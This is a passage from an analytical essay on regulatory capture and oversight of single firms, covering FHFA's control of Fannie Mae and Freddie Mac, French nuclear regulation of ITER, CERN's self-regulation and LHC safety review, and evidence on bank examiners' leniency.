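FHFA has spent eighteen years regulating companies that it also controls. The companies can hardly refuse the agency information or campaign against it, which removes one source of weakness. But this control also creates a conflict, because the agency judges the safety of companies while being responsible for how they are run. The separate boards put some distance between the two jobs.

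Much of that distance disappeared in March 2025, when Bill Pulte, President Trump's choice to lead FHFA, became chairman of both boards within days of taking office, as ABA Banking Journal's *FHFA director named chair of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac* (2025) reported from the companies' regulatory filings. Pulte also dismissed 14 of the 25 board members, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the changes. Six Democratic senators complained in a letter published by the Office of Senator Reed (2025) that Fannie Mae's entire audit committee had gone, leaving no financial expert on the board of a company with a history of false accounts.

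The senators also argued that the appointments were illegal. The U.S. Code (2011) bars FHFA's director from holding "any office, position, or employment" in a company the agency regulates, and FindLaw's *12 U.S.C. § 4512*, a later copy, has the same wording. According to the senators, FHFA's own regulations also require both chairmen to be independent of the agency. The statute's wording makes no exception for a company in conservatorship. A defender of the arrangement could fairly argue that Pulte gained no power from the title, because the conservator already has every power a chairman could use, but the ban does not depend on whether a post adds power.

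Another part of the law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *12 U.S.C. § 4523*, bars the director and other senior officials from accepting pay from either mortgage company for two years after they leave the agency. Since Congress forbade a former director to work for Fannie Mae during that period, it probably did not mean to let a sitting director chair the company.

The political leadership of the regulator took charge of the companies. This is not regulatory capture, because the companies did not bring it about, but the effect on supervision could be similar. American Banker's *Fannie Mae earnings fall as Pulte pledges turnaround* reported that Pulte spoke on a Fannie Mae earnings call of the chance to "generate more earnings" while keeping the company safe. Any chairman might say that, but a separate regulator would then have to decide whether the extra earnings came from taking more risk. At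 FHFA, Pulte is also the person ultimately responsible for that decision.

FHFA has also lost expertise. The Consumer Federation of America says the agency has lost 25 percent of its staff of around 730, and cites media reports that it had to rush to rehire people it had dismissed, because it needed them to plan a sale of shares in the two companies.

The main independent check inside FHFA is its inspector general, who investigates both the agency and fraud involving the companies. For the budget year that began in October 2026, the inspector general's office asked for $57.6 million and FHFA allotted it $20 million. The office told Congress that it would have to cut its staff by 70 to 80 percent and end essentially all criminal investigations, according to a letter from Democratic senators published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Newhouse (2026), in *Housing finance agency chief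 moves to slash watchdog's budget*, also reported the warning. Kurtz (2026), in *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him*, thinks the cut looks like retaliation because the office had taken part in an earlier investigation of Pulte. Kurtz is a hostile commentator, and the timing alone does not prove the motive.

Whatever the reason for the cut to the inspector general's budget, the 2008 act made it possible. Congress had controlled OFHEO's budget, and Fannie Mae's lobbyists could influence Congress, so the act let the new agency, FHFA, fund itself through fees. But the inspector general's money comes out of the same fees, through FHFA. The senators argue that the act obliges FHFA to collect enough to cover the office's reasonable costs, and until this year it had always passed on the funds. If FHFA can reduce the budget of the inspector general who investigates it, the inspector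 general is in much the same position as OFHEO was.

In June 2026 Trump also made Pulte acting director of national intelligence, and Pulte kept his other three jobs, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Trump Names FHFA Director Bill Pulte Acting Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). Pulte still chaired both companies in early October, as Kurtz noted, and Carbonaro (2026), in *Trump unveils two major housing moves*, identified him as FHFA's director later that month. The administration had hoped to return the companies to private ownership. FHFA, like OFHEO before it, would then have supervised two firms with shareholders and a reason to lobby against it. By mid-November that effort had collapsed, according to Pascus (2026), in *How the push to privatization fell apart*.

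## ITER and CERN: host states as safety regulators of a one-of-a-kind laboratory

At FHFA, one person ended up in charge of both the regulator and the companies it regulates. An international laboratory can have the opposite problem, because there may be no regulator with power over it. States that found an organisation together usually grant it immunities so that the host country can't use its courts or police to control something that belongs to all of them. But the laboratory is still in that country, and a leak of radioactive gas would harm people nearby whatever its legal status.

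The founders of ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in southern France, put it under French nuclear safety law. CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the Franco-Swiss border, makes most of its own rules.

### ITER under French law

ITER has seven members: the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. It is meant to show that fusing hydrogen nuclei can release ten times as much power as it takes to heat the fuel. The fuel will be a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons separate from their atoms, and magnets will hold it inside a doughnut-shaped steel chamber called the vacuum vessel. One of the fuel's two ingredients, tritium, is radioactive, and the reaction releases neutrons that make the surrounding steel radioactive too.

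The ITER Organization, the international body that runs the project, has privileges and immunities in France under an agreement signed in 2007. But Article 14 of its founding treaty requires it to "observe applicable laws and regulations of the Host State" on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing and several related matters. According to its *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026), it is therefore a nuclear operator answerable to the French government and the French nuclear regulator. The regulator, ASN, became ASNR when it merged with its technical institute at the start of 2025.

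A French nuclear operator needs a government decree before it can build a plant. It submits 14 sets of documents, including a preliminary safety report, and the public can comment. It needs another authorisation before it brings in radioactive material. It must then reassess the plant's safety every ten years and get a new decree to dismantle the plant. ITER applied in 2010 and received its decree in November 2012.

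A year later ASN set detailed requirements for construction, including hold points, which are stages that ITER may not begin without ASN's approval. According to the ITER Organization's *Under constant scrutiny*, ASN let ITER pour the concrete slab under the reactor building in 2014 and construct the building's north wall in 2016. The next hold point was the assembly of the reactor.

Hold points solve part of the problem that Ayres and Braithwaite saw in agencies whose only real sanction is to revoke a licence. A regulator that refuses to approve one stage delays the project without ending it. The regulator also doesn't have to catch the operator breaking a rule, because the operator has to submit evidence and wait for an answer.

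### The refusal of January 2022

On 1 February 2021, ITER asked ASN for permission to assemble the reactor. ASN had a year to reply and refused a week before the deadline. Its letter, *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (2022), gave several kinds of reasons.

The vacuum vessel consists of nine sectors, each several storeys tall, which robots will weld into a ring. The first two to arrive were misshapen along the edges where they were supposed to meet. ASN could not be sure that the planned methods for welding them and checking the welds would work.

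The regulator, ASN, also doubted ITER's calculations for the building. The slab had come away from some of the bearings that protect it from earthquakes, but ITER's model left this out. It also left out the most severe earthquake the building has to withstand and recent changes in the weight of the equipment. ASN had allowed ITER to pour the slab in 2014 on the understanding that ITER would check the final weights before installing the reactor.

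ITER expected its experiments to produce more neutrons than the maximum its designers were supposed to allow for. Its maps of radiation levels did not properly account for the steel becoming more radioactive over time, and did not show that people in adjoining buildings would be safe.

ITER could not fix these problems one at a time. If the radiation maps showed that workers needed more shielding, the slab would have to carry the extra weight. ASN therefore asked for a finished design instead of further answers on each point, and suggested a thorough design review with outside help.

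ITER described the refusal much more mildly. In *The next step in ITER licensing*, Perrier (2022), who heads ITER's safety department, called it a request for "some further clarifications" that had not affected the schedule. Perrier also explained that the hold point barred ITER from welding two sectors together, because welding was irreversible. ITER could still lower sectors into the assembly pit, and it lowered one in May 2022, although ASN had urged it not to do anything to the misshapen sectors that would be hard to undo.

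Later that year ITER announced it had also found corrosion cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields, which fit closely around the vessel. In 2023 it lifted out the installed sector for repair, and work on the reactor stopped. These faults would have delayed ITER whatever the regulator did. But if ASN had released the hold point in February 2022, ITER could have begun welding before it knew about the cracks, and the repairs would have been far harder.

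The regulator had tried to catch manufacturing faults earlier. Before the first sector left South Korea, French inspectors spent two days at its manufacturer, Hyundai Heavy Industries. They found no departures from the specifications and asked for no corrections, but the sector later turned out to be one of the misshapen ones. A two-day visit to a factory 9,000 kilometres away is a weak check on work that takes years. The inspectors may also have had nothing to find, because the steel warped when workers welded the sector's four segments together, possibly after the visit.

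The regulator, ASN, relies mostly on ITER to report problems in such factories. After inspections in 2022, ASN criticised a "lack of safety culture" in the handling of some manufacturing faults, including the misshapen sectors, and reminded ITER to provide information promptly and in full.

### An exemption for the vacuum vessel

Cooling water circulates under pressure between the two steel walls of ITER's vacuum vessel. In 2009 ITER proposed that the vessel be classed as nuclear pressure equipment, a category whose strict manufacturing and inspection rules grew out of experience with ordinary nuclear reactors. In March 2025 it asked for an exemption. The request, *Exclusion de la Chambre à Vide d'ITER* (Martinez, 2025), argued that ITER should never have proposed the classification.

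French law exempts casings and machinery, such as engines, turbines and pumps, if pressure is not a significant factor in their design. ITER argued that the vessel is a casing whose walls have to be thick to withstand a loss of control of the plasma. The plasma can then drift up or down and strike the wall, and the resulting electric currents and magnetic fields put enormous forces on the steel. The walls would have to be just as thick even with no water between them.

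To support this, ITER calculated how much the steel would deform under these forces and under water pressure. The regulator's experts thought ITER had made the comparison too favourable by using a very rare and severe plasma event, when its own guide to exemptions called for a comparison in normal operation. ASNR's *Avis d'expertise n° 2025-00128 du 16 décembre 2025* (2025) reports what happened when ITER redid the comparison with a milder event, and then with stresses instead of deformations.

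| Comparison | Plasma forces relative to water pressure |
|---|---|
| ITER's request: severe event, pressure during experiments (11 bar) | 14.86 |
| ITER's request: severe event, highest pressure (18 bar) | 4.43 |
| Milder event, highest pressure, deformation | 2.7 |
| Milder event, highest pressure, stress in ordinary areas | at least 2.5 |
| Milder event, highest pressure, stress in awkwardly shaped areas | at least 2 |

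ASNR granted the exemption, with conditions, on 14 April 2026. Its *Décision nº 2026-DC-042* (2026) keeps the vessel under nuclear safety law as a component important for protection. ITER has a year to list the safety requirements the vessel must meet. An approved inspection body must check the vessel's manufacture and installation, and ITER must set a limit on weld defects strict enough to prevent a sudden rupture.

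ITER and much of the fusion industry consider the decision sensible for a new kind of machine. The ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026) presents the old classification as a leftover from reactors in which pressure is the main load. Other countries are also moving away from rules written for such reactors. Britain regulates fusion machines like other uses of radioactive material outside the nuclear industry, and the American NRC has proposed its own rules for them, according to Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026). The physical argument is also sound but limited. ITER calculates that the vessel could withstand 48.9 bar of water pressure on its own and will never face more than 18 bar, a level reached only when operators heat the vessel to clean it, with no plasma inside.

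A more suspicious reading is that the decision was a concession to the only organisation that knows how to build the machine. ITER worked under the classification for sixteen years and asked to leave it after its sectors had turned out misshapen and before its hardest welding. Its director-general had made the issue a priority soon after taking office in 2022, and welcomed the decision partly because it would help the schedule and lead to new guidelines on the size of acceptable defects. ITER had also lowered the planned cleaning pressure, which improved the ratios.

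The commissioners also went further than their experts by describing the pressure loads as small compared with the plasma forces. The experts had found that the plasma forces were only twice as large in places, and did not say whether that ratio met the legal test. They had also noted that the pressure rules could apply if one counted every force that might burst the vessel. Every figure in the table came from ITER, because the experts asked ITER for new calculations instead of running their own. Japan's NRA relied on Chubu's earthquake calculations in the same way.

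The evidence for a sensible fit is stronger. ASNR's experts knew enough to spot a flattering comparison and ask for a better one, which the NRA's reviewers failed to do at Hamaoka. ASNR published their doubts and kept most of the protection that the pressure rules provided. But the exemption lets ITER propose the limit on weld defects, and a loose limit would support the suspicious reading. ASNR can still reject a limit it considers too loose, because ITER has to include its new requirements for the vessel in its next application to release the assembly hold point.

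### Seven sectors in the pit

That hold point is still the main barrier to finishing the vessel. In its report on 2025, ASNR confirmed that ITER may not begin assembling the vessel without authorisation, and expected an application in 2026. Meanwhile, ITER has kept lowering sectors into the pit. It placed the seventh of nine on 26 November 2026 and plans to place the last two by mid-2027, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026). Twelve robots will then need about 30 months to weld the sectors together (Hochwarth, *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang*, 2026).

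Each sector ITER places in the pit makes a refusal by ASNR more disruptive. ITER can remove a sector, as it did in 2023, but that one stood alone. By the end of 2025, ITER had connected the magnets of two neighbouring sectors. ITER is keeping to its schedule, and nothing suggests that it wants to pressure ASNR into approval, as one FAA official suspected Boeing of doing with the 787's wings. But ASNR may still come under the same kind of pressure.

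ASNR will face this difficulty again, because ITER can't show that its later experiments will be safe until it has data from the early ones. In 2024 ITER proposed to make its safety case in stages, and ASN found this appropriate for an exploratory project. But ASN warned of an "industrial risk" that ITER might spend years and billions on a machine and then be unable to show that the next stage was safe. By calling this a risk to the project, ASN made clear in advance that sunk costs would not count as evidence of safety. It is uncertain whether the regulator could hold to that position against seven governments.

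The regulator has so far remained critical. It inspected ITER five times in 2025 and found that the project was not adequately considering the effects of its many design changes. In February 2026 inspectors arrived unannounced and examined, among other things, how ITER was investigating a suspected fraud over a plan for lifting equipment.

### CERN's own rules

CERN is the usual model for proposals to build a joint international AI laboratory, but it is far freer from its hosts' control than ITER is. In *Safety at ITER* (2011), Poole pointed out that ITER accepted French licensing although it has the same kind of legal status as CERN and the United Nations. CERN's founding states did not require such licensing in the 1950s. Its premises are inviolable, so French and Swiss officials enter by agreement, and it can make the internal rules it needs to operate.

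CERN agreed with France in 2000 to follow procedures modelled on those for French nuclear installations for its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). But the collider's 27-kilometre tunnel crosses the border into Switzerland, which had its own arrangements with the laboratory. In November 2010 CERN, France and Switzerland signed a single agreement on radiation protection and the safety of CERN's installations.

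Under this agreement CERN remains responsible for safety. It writes its own radiation rules, drawing on the law of both countries and on European standards, and gives the two national authorities, ASNR and the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health, documents showing how it meets them. The authorities review these documents and visit the site together. They can question and recommend, but they don't license CERN's accelerators as ASNR licenses ITER. A safety unit inside CERN enforces the rules day to day and reports to the director-general, who is also responsible for running the accelerators.

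The host states have some leverage, because CERN has to send its radioactive waste to French and Swiss disposal sites, which accept it on their own terms. The hazard is also smaller than at ITER. An accelerator holds no large stock of tritium and stops producing radiation almost as soon as operators switch off the beam, although some of its parts stay radioactive. Lighter supervision may therefore be reasonable, but it depends on CERN's continued cooperation.

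### Who judged the collider

Before the LHC started in September 2008, some people feared that its collisions could create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Neither host's radiation authority was responsible for assessing such a claim, so CERN commissioned its own review. Six physicists, mostly from other institutions, reported in 2003 that they had found no danger. A second group, with four of its five members from CERN, updated the review in 2008. The laboratory's Scientific Policy Committee, a body of outside scientists who advise its governing council, then endorsed the result.

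The main argument was that the Earth and other bodies have survived billions of years of being struck by cosmic rays, particles from space, with more energy than the LHC can produce. This argument had one gap. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly through the Earth at nearly the speed of light, while one made by two colliding beams might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it. Steven Giddings, an American physicist, and Michelangelo Mangano, a member of the 2008 group, therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes. These stars survive for billions of years, so either such black holes don't form or they do no harm on any timescale that matters.

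Critics complained that the assessors were insiders, a complaint the law professor Eric Johnson made most carefully in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). Particle physicists had the expertise to judge the risk, but many had built their careers around the collider, and even those employed elsewhere hoped to use its results. Johnson also observed that the case for safety had changed. Physicists first thought that colliders could not make black holes, then thought that any black holes would evaporate at once, and finally relied on the evidence from stars. Their conclusion that the collider was safe may be correct, but the changes in their reasoning give outsiders some cause for suspicion.

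Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg raised a different objection in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A proof that a disaster is almost impossible is only as reliable as the proof itself:

P(disaster) = P(argument sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose an argument that seems sound makes the risk negligible, but there is one chance in 10,000 that it contains a serious mistake, and one chance in 1,000 of disaster if it does. The overall risk is then about one in 10 million, or 800 expected deaths with eight billion lives at stake. The physicists had more than one independent argument, which reduces the chance that all of them are wrong. But if the same small community produces and checks every argument, its members may all miss the same mistake.

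No court settled whether the collider was safe. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed a lawsuit against it in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, and Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint in 2010 because the complainant had not coherently explained how the alleged damage would occur.

The critics were right that physicists with a stake in the collider had judged its safety, but the physicists' argument rested on published theory and on stars that any astronomer can observe, so a hostile expert could look for errors in it. Boeing's regulators could not have done the same with MCAS, because only Boeing had the facts. CERN could have answered much of the complaint by paying astrophysicists with no stake in the collider to attack the argument. The LHC has since run for years without producing a detectable black hole, which supports the physicists' conclusion but is little evidence of whether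 their procedure would have caught a real danger.

Nine days after the first beams circulated, a faulty electrical connection between two magnets released tonnes of helium into the tunnel and put the collider out of action for more than a year. Nobody was hurt. The safety reviews had examined risks from exotic physics but had not covered ordinary electrical faults like this one.

### A regulator with other sites to watch

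ITER is the only machine of its kind, but its regulator, ASNR, oversees all civil nuclear activity in France, including 57 power reactors, fuel factories, research sites and radiotherapy in hospitals. ASNR's budget comes from the French state and would hardly change if ITER closed. An inspector who annoys ITER's managers can spend the rest of a career on other sites, an option OFHEO's examiners did not have because they oversaw only two companies.

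The regulator also learned from the other sites much of what it needed to know to refuse ITER in 2022. Most of its objections concerned concrete, earthquakes, welds and workers' exposure to radiation, which matter at any nuclear plant. It can even compare ITER, roughly, with the research reactor that France's atomic energy commission is building next door. In its report on 2023, ASN praised that project's "effective and satisfactory handling" of the main construction faults, a year after it criticised ITER's handling of its own. The machines are very different, but both builders have to record faults, report them to the regulator and repair them properly.

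This advantage is smaller when a question concerns fusion itself. Estimates of the forces that a plasma will exert on ITER's vessel are extrapolated from smaller machines, as ITER's safety staff acknowledge, and most people who could check them work for or with ITER. The 2026 exemption depended on these forces, and it is the case in which ASNR relied most on ITER's figures.

ASNR can also refuse ITER more freely because no household gets electricity from it. A delay costs the members money and postpones research. The regulator has less freedom with Électricité de France, the state-owned company that operates all 57 of France's power reactors and supplies most of the country's electricity.

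## Is capture diagnosed too often? Bank examiners and the standard of proof

Official inquiries blamed regulatory capture for the failures that preceded the 737 MAX crashes and the Fukushima accident. The economist Gary Becker called the "disgraceful regulation" of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac an example of capture. Carpenter and Moss, who quote Becker and other commentators blaming capture for recent disasters, argue that such charges are often plausible but that accusers seldom prove them.

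### What a charge of capture has to show

Anyone who alleges capture should first say what the public interest requires, precisely enough for others to dispute it. They should then show that policy shifted away from it and towards what the industry wanted. Finally, they should show that the industry set out to cause this shift and that its actions plausibly explain an appreciable part of it.

Suppose a harbour office raises the number of passengers a ferry may carry, a month after the ferry company asked it to. To show capture, a critic would have to explain why the old limit was better for the public, since the higher one also shortens queues, and rule out other reasons for the change, such as a new study of the hull. The company's profit from the decision gives it a motive, which is reason to investigate, but Carpenter and Moss don't accept motive as proof.

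Some famous evidence of capture falls short of this standard. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the federal commission that regulated railroads. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older. Scholars have long quoted the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only what a lawyer with a stake in the matter expected to happen.

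Other scholars have followed Stigler's advice to deduce the purpose of a regulation from who benefits from it. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi noted that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to a rule on cotton dust once they complied with it. He presumed that they now valued the rule because it kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also survive because American rules are hard to change or because the public supports it.

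A regulator that favours nobody can still produce rules that help established firms. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) shows this with a mathematical model of an agency that approves new drugs. Approvals are hard to reverse, so the agency keeps studying a drug for as long as it expects the value of new information to outweigh the harm from delay.

Suppose the agency will accept a drug that harms up to 12 patients in a million. It knows one manufacturer well and is confident that this firm's drug would harm 10. It knows little about a newcomer, whose drug is equally likely to harm nobody or 16. The newcomer's drug is safer on average, harming 8. But another trial could show that it harms 16 and should be rejected, whereas another trial of the familiar firm's drug would probably not change the decision. The agency therefore approves the familiar drug at once and makes the newcomer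 wait.

In Carpenter's model, the first drug for a disease also has an advantage over later ones, even when the later ones are known to be better, partly because the agency responds to pressure from organised patients. Delay also hurts small companies more, since they have less money to survive the wait. If a dominant firm gets faster approvals than its small competitors, the reason may simply be that the agency knows the firm better.

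The drawback of the strict standard is that it is so hard to meet. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls it "exceptionally demanding" and notes that Carpenter and Moss themselves doubt that any case meets it without controversy. Their best candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which restricted entry to the American airline industry until Congress abolished it, but even there they find the airlines' role hard to prove.

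In the conclusion to their book, Moss and Carpenter also suggest that most regulatory systems, and perhaps all, are weakly captured, but that strong capture, which makes regulation worse than none, is far less common. Although they complain that others allege capture too often, their main objection is to how critics use the allegation, which is often to demand that the government abolish the rules. Dickinson, for example, gives the risk of capture by large technology companies as one reason not to write new laws for AI.

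Abolishing regulation would be an especially poor remedy for what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms get regulation weakened or left unenforced, because it would give those firms what they wanted. Older theories were mostly about firms that wanted more regulation to keep competitors out, but a safety regulator that oversees a single firm is more likely to face corrosive capture. Japan responded to Fukushima by replacing its regulator with a stronger one.

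The standard of proof for capture should depend on the consequences of finding it. Accusing officials of serving a company, or closing their agency, calls for strong evidence. Having a second team check some of an agency's decisions costs little and is worth doing even if nobody has shown capture. Carpenter and Moss accept that governments will almost always have to make practical judgements on inconclusive evidence.

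### Examiners inside the banks

Their standard is hardest to meet when officials sincerely agree with the firm. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes three ways a firm can win such agreement without bribes, promised jobs or good arguments.

The first is identity, since people trust those they see as members of their own group. In laboratory experiments, people sorted into arbitrary groups gave more money to members of their own group and punished them less. The second is status. In another experiment, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz results but in fact more or less at random, and the stars received better offers in a bargaining game. The last is relationships, because people care what those they meet regularly think of them. Supermarket cashiers worked faster when productive colleagues stood behind them and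 could see them, but only if they often shared shifts.

These experiments use simple tasks with small stakes, so they show that the mechanisms exist but not how strongly a regulator is affected. Kwak expects the effect to be largest when regulators and industry staff have similar backgrounds and many social ties, the industry has high status and an admirable purpose, and the questions are too technical to settle easily. A regulator that deals with one prestigious firm will often meet most of these conditions, and it has fewer other people to talk to. In early 2011 the head of the US derivatives regulator estimated that over 90 percent of the agency's 475 recent meetings had been with large institutions or corporations, although its new rules affected many other groups.

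Regulators of very large banks station examiners inside them. Kwak describes a 2010 visit to one such bank by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied. The person worked for the bank's existing regulator.

The best-known evidence on such examiners comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the branch of the American central bank that supervises many of Wall Street's largest firms. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a former professor at Columbia Business School, to find out why its supervision had failed before the financial crisis. Muckraker Farm's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), a repost of an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, quotes Beim's confidential report. The report said that examiners were afraid to make mistakes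 or contradict their superiors. Some people believed that supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and had therefore been less aggressive in finding and following up problems. One supervisor told Beim that they had seen regulatory capture within three weeks of starting the job.

Dudley had commissioned the review to improve the organisation, which makes its harsh findings more credible. But the findings describe what employees believed, and Beim collected them just after a crisis that had made earlier compromises look foolish. Beim was blunter later, saying that staff who spoke out were "frequently hammered down", according to Central Banking's *New York Fed consultant slams bank's 'intensely deferential' regulatory culture*.

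The New York Fed then hired a group of expert examiners, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had spent more than 13 years helping banks comply with regulations. It placed her at Goldman Sachs in late 2011 and fired her after seven months, ProPublica reports. Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations at work, which ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life made public in September 2014.

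Segarra had concluded that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest, such as advising both sides of a deal. In a 40-minute meeting the week before her dismissal, her boss repeatedly tried to persuade her to change this finding, according to Boing Boing (2014). She offered to go through her evidence with more senior officials and accept it if they overruled her. In another recording, the most senior Fed official stationed at Goldman called one of its deals "legal but shady", according to This American Life's *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra*.

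The New York Fed rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it based personnel decisions only on performance. Some colleagues had complained that Segarra was abrasive. Goldman said her concerns were mistaken. She sued, claiming the Fed had retaliated against her for the finding. A judge dismissed the case because the facts didn't fit the statute she relied on, without deciding whether she was right.

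The recordings don't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. They contain no known evidence that Goldman asked for Segarra's dismissal or for the change to her finding. Her boss may honestly have thought that what Goldman had amounted to a policy. An examiner who calls a deal shady but legal may have no power to stop it. The recordings come from one worried examiner at one bank, so they can't show how often such conversations took place.

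Examiners' dependence on the banks they supervise could lead to cultural capture. Jake Bernstein, the ProPublica reporter, explained in WILL's *Former Fed Bank Examiner Says Secret Tapes Show Fed Leniency* that examiners see the bank's staff every day and need information from them. A friendly examiner gets that information more easily, and friendliness can become deference.

### Telling sympathy from honest agreement

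Kwak thinks it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided a policy, because anyone who holds a belief can give several reasons for it. One of Kwak's examples is a 1992 lawsuit in which a Californian, Barbara Smiley, alleged that Citibank's credit card late fees broke California law. While the case was under way, Citibank's federal regulator proposed a rule that counted late fees as interest. The bank then had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where it had put its card business because the rules there suited it. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Smiley lost.

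The regulator's intervention plainly helped Citibank. But the regulator's officials could have believed, with some reason, that freeing banks from fifty sets of state limits would make credit cheaper. Asking them would not show whether they had been captured, because officials who had absorbed the bank's outlook would sincerely give the same answer.

An agency could test whether the source of an argument sways its officials by showing some of them a bank's case for a rule under the bank's name, and showing others the same text without the name. If the first group agreed much more often, they would be influenced partly by the bank's status or familiarity.

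Kwak expects beliefs that rest on identity or status to resist rational argument, so whether officials change their minds is also evidence about capture. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that freer financial markets were making the world's financial system less stable. A vice chair of the Fed and a former Treasury secretary strongly criticised Rajan, and policy didn't change. Rajan was right, but one conference paper is a weak test of whether officials resist rational argument, and economists with no attachment to Wall Street could also have found it unconvincing in 2005.

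A third way to test for capture is to compare examiners who are close to a bank with examiners who are not. Closeness brings knowledge as well as sympathy, so an examiner who has spent years at a bank may be lenient because the bank is sound in ways that an outsider would miss. The bank's later performance helps to separate these explanations. If close examiners are lenient because they know more, the banks they rate generously should not get into trouble more often than others.

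### The same bank under two examiners

Researchers came close to this comparison by studying banks that state and federal examiners took turns inspecting. Most American banks hold state rather than federal charters. Under a 1994 law, many of these banks alternate between their state's examiners and those of a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Each turn usually lasts 12 or 18 months, depending on the bank's size. Both sets of examiners apply the same rules and rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5.

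*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared how state and federal examiners rated the same banks from 1996 to 2010. The two rotate, and neither the bank nor the examiner chooses the year. Comparing banks that have strict regulators with banks that have lenient ones instead would be misleading, since a weak bank may choose a lenient regulator.

| | Federal examiners | State examiners |
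|---|---|---|
| Share of all downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Share of downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| Share of all upgrades | 45% | 55% |

The difference was greatest in the rating of a bank's management, where examiners have the most room for judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners. Some began adjusting their accounts in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, so the real gap in strictness may be larger than the gap in ratings.

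The later results suggest that state examiners were too lenient, rather than that federal examiners were too harsh. States with a wide gap between the two had more bank failures. For individual banks, a one-standard-deviation increase in the past gap was associated with a 40 percent higher chance of later serious trouble. This pattern would be surprising if state examiners had been generous because they knew their local banks better. Agarwal and colleagues caution that they can't prove the leniency caused the failures, because lenient examiners weren't assigned to states at random.

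They then tested three possible explanations. Concern for the local economy mattered most. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap widened by about half. A lack of skill and training also mattered. States that spent more of their budgets on training, and states with more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard.

The third possible motive was corruption, including hopes of a job in banking. Measures of a state's general level of corruption did not predict lenient ratings. States whose examiners more often moved to private financial firms were stricter, perhaps because those firms hired the better examiners. In an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) said that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. The 2013 version found no support for this, although it used the same natural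 experiment. The rotation gives strong evidence that state examiners were more lenient, but the evidence about the reasons comes from ordinary correlations between states, which can change as researchers add or redefine measures.

The test for corruption would also miss any influence that banks had equally in all states, or over federal examiners, because it compares states with one another. Nobody measured identity, status or friendship. The finding that experienced examiners were stricter counts slightly against the idea that long contact makes examiners sympathetic to a bank, but an examiner can gain experience at many banks without staying long at any of them.

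Most of these banks were also small, with average assets of $95 million to $160 million in 1996, so the results may not apply to examiners at a bank like Goldman Sachs. Within the sample, state examiners were more lenient towards larger banks. This could be because larger banks pay the state more fees, employ more people or are harder to understand.

The result on unemployment matters most for a regulator with a single firm. State examiners seem to have been lenient with banks because they worried about local jobs and lending, without any bank having to ask. Officials who regulate a region's only large employer would worry about this even more. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, such leniency is not capture, because the firm did nothing to cause it, but it protects the public no better than capture would.

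A single-firm regulator can't repeat the study on itself, because two teams examining the firm in alternate years would each produce only five ratings in ten years. The regulator would learn more if both teams separately rated the same evidence, as the FAA could have done with Boeing's aircraft.

Newer studies have much larger samples, but they mostly measure what regulators hear, not why they act. Tran and colleagues' study of comments on AI policy describes Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When an agency cited a public comment, it left the binding text unchanged about two thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, which Love attributes partly to the agencies wanting a record that will stand up in court. An investigator who counted how often an agency mentioned a company could therefore mistake legal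 caution for influence. However, Susan Yackee and colleagues do find that businesses have a disproportionate effect on final rules.

### Four other explanations

Regulators can fail the public because they have too few resources or too little legal power, because politicians press them, or because the firm deceives them. The table gives the main evidence for capture at the FAA, NISA and OFHEO, then applies these explanations to each.

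| | FAA and Boeing | NISA and the utilities | OFHEO and Fannie Mae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that moved away from the public interest | Managers accepted the MAX's exposed rudder cable against the advice of 13 technical experts | NISA tolerated years of delay in reinforcing Fukushima Daiichi | Congress set capital requirements too low for the risks |
| Action by the firm | Boeing sought approval, but why managers agreed is unknown | Utilities lobbied against giving NISA power over old plants | Fannie Mae lobbied to keep the law and the agency weak |
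| Too few resources | Strong: two technical staff per airliner programme | Strong: officials changed posts every two or three years | Partial: budget delays left posts empty |
| Weak law | Partial: an amended certificate covered only changes | Strong: NISA could not apply new standards to old plants | Strong: the act fixed minimum capital |
| Political pressure | Partial: Congress wanted faster certification | Strong: NISA's own ministry promoted nuclear power | Strong: Congress voted its budget and backed looser limits |
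| Deception | Strong for MCAS, none known for the cable | Strong: TEPCO held back its 15.7-metre tsunami estimate | Strong for the accounts, weak for the capital rules |

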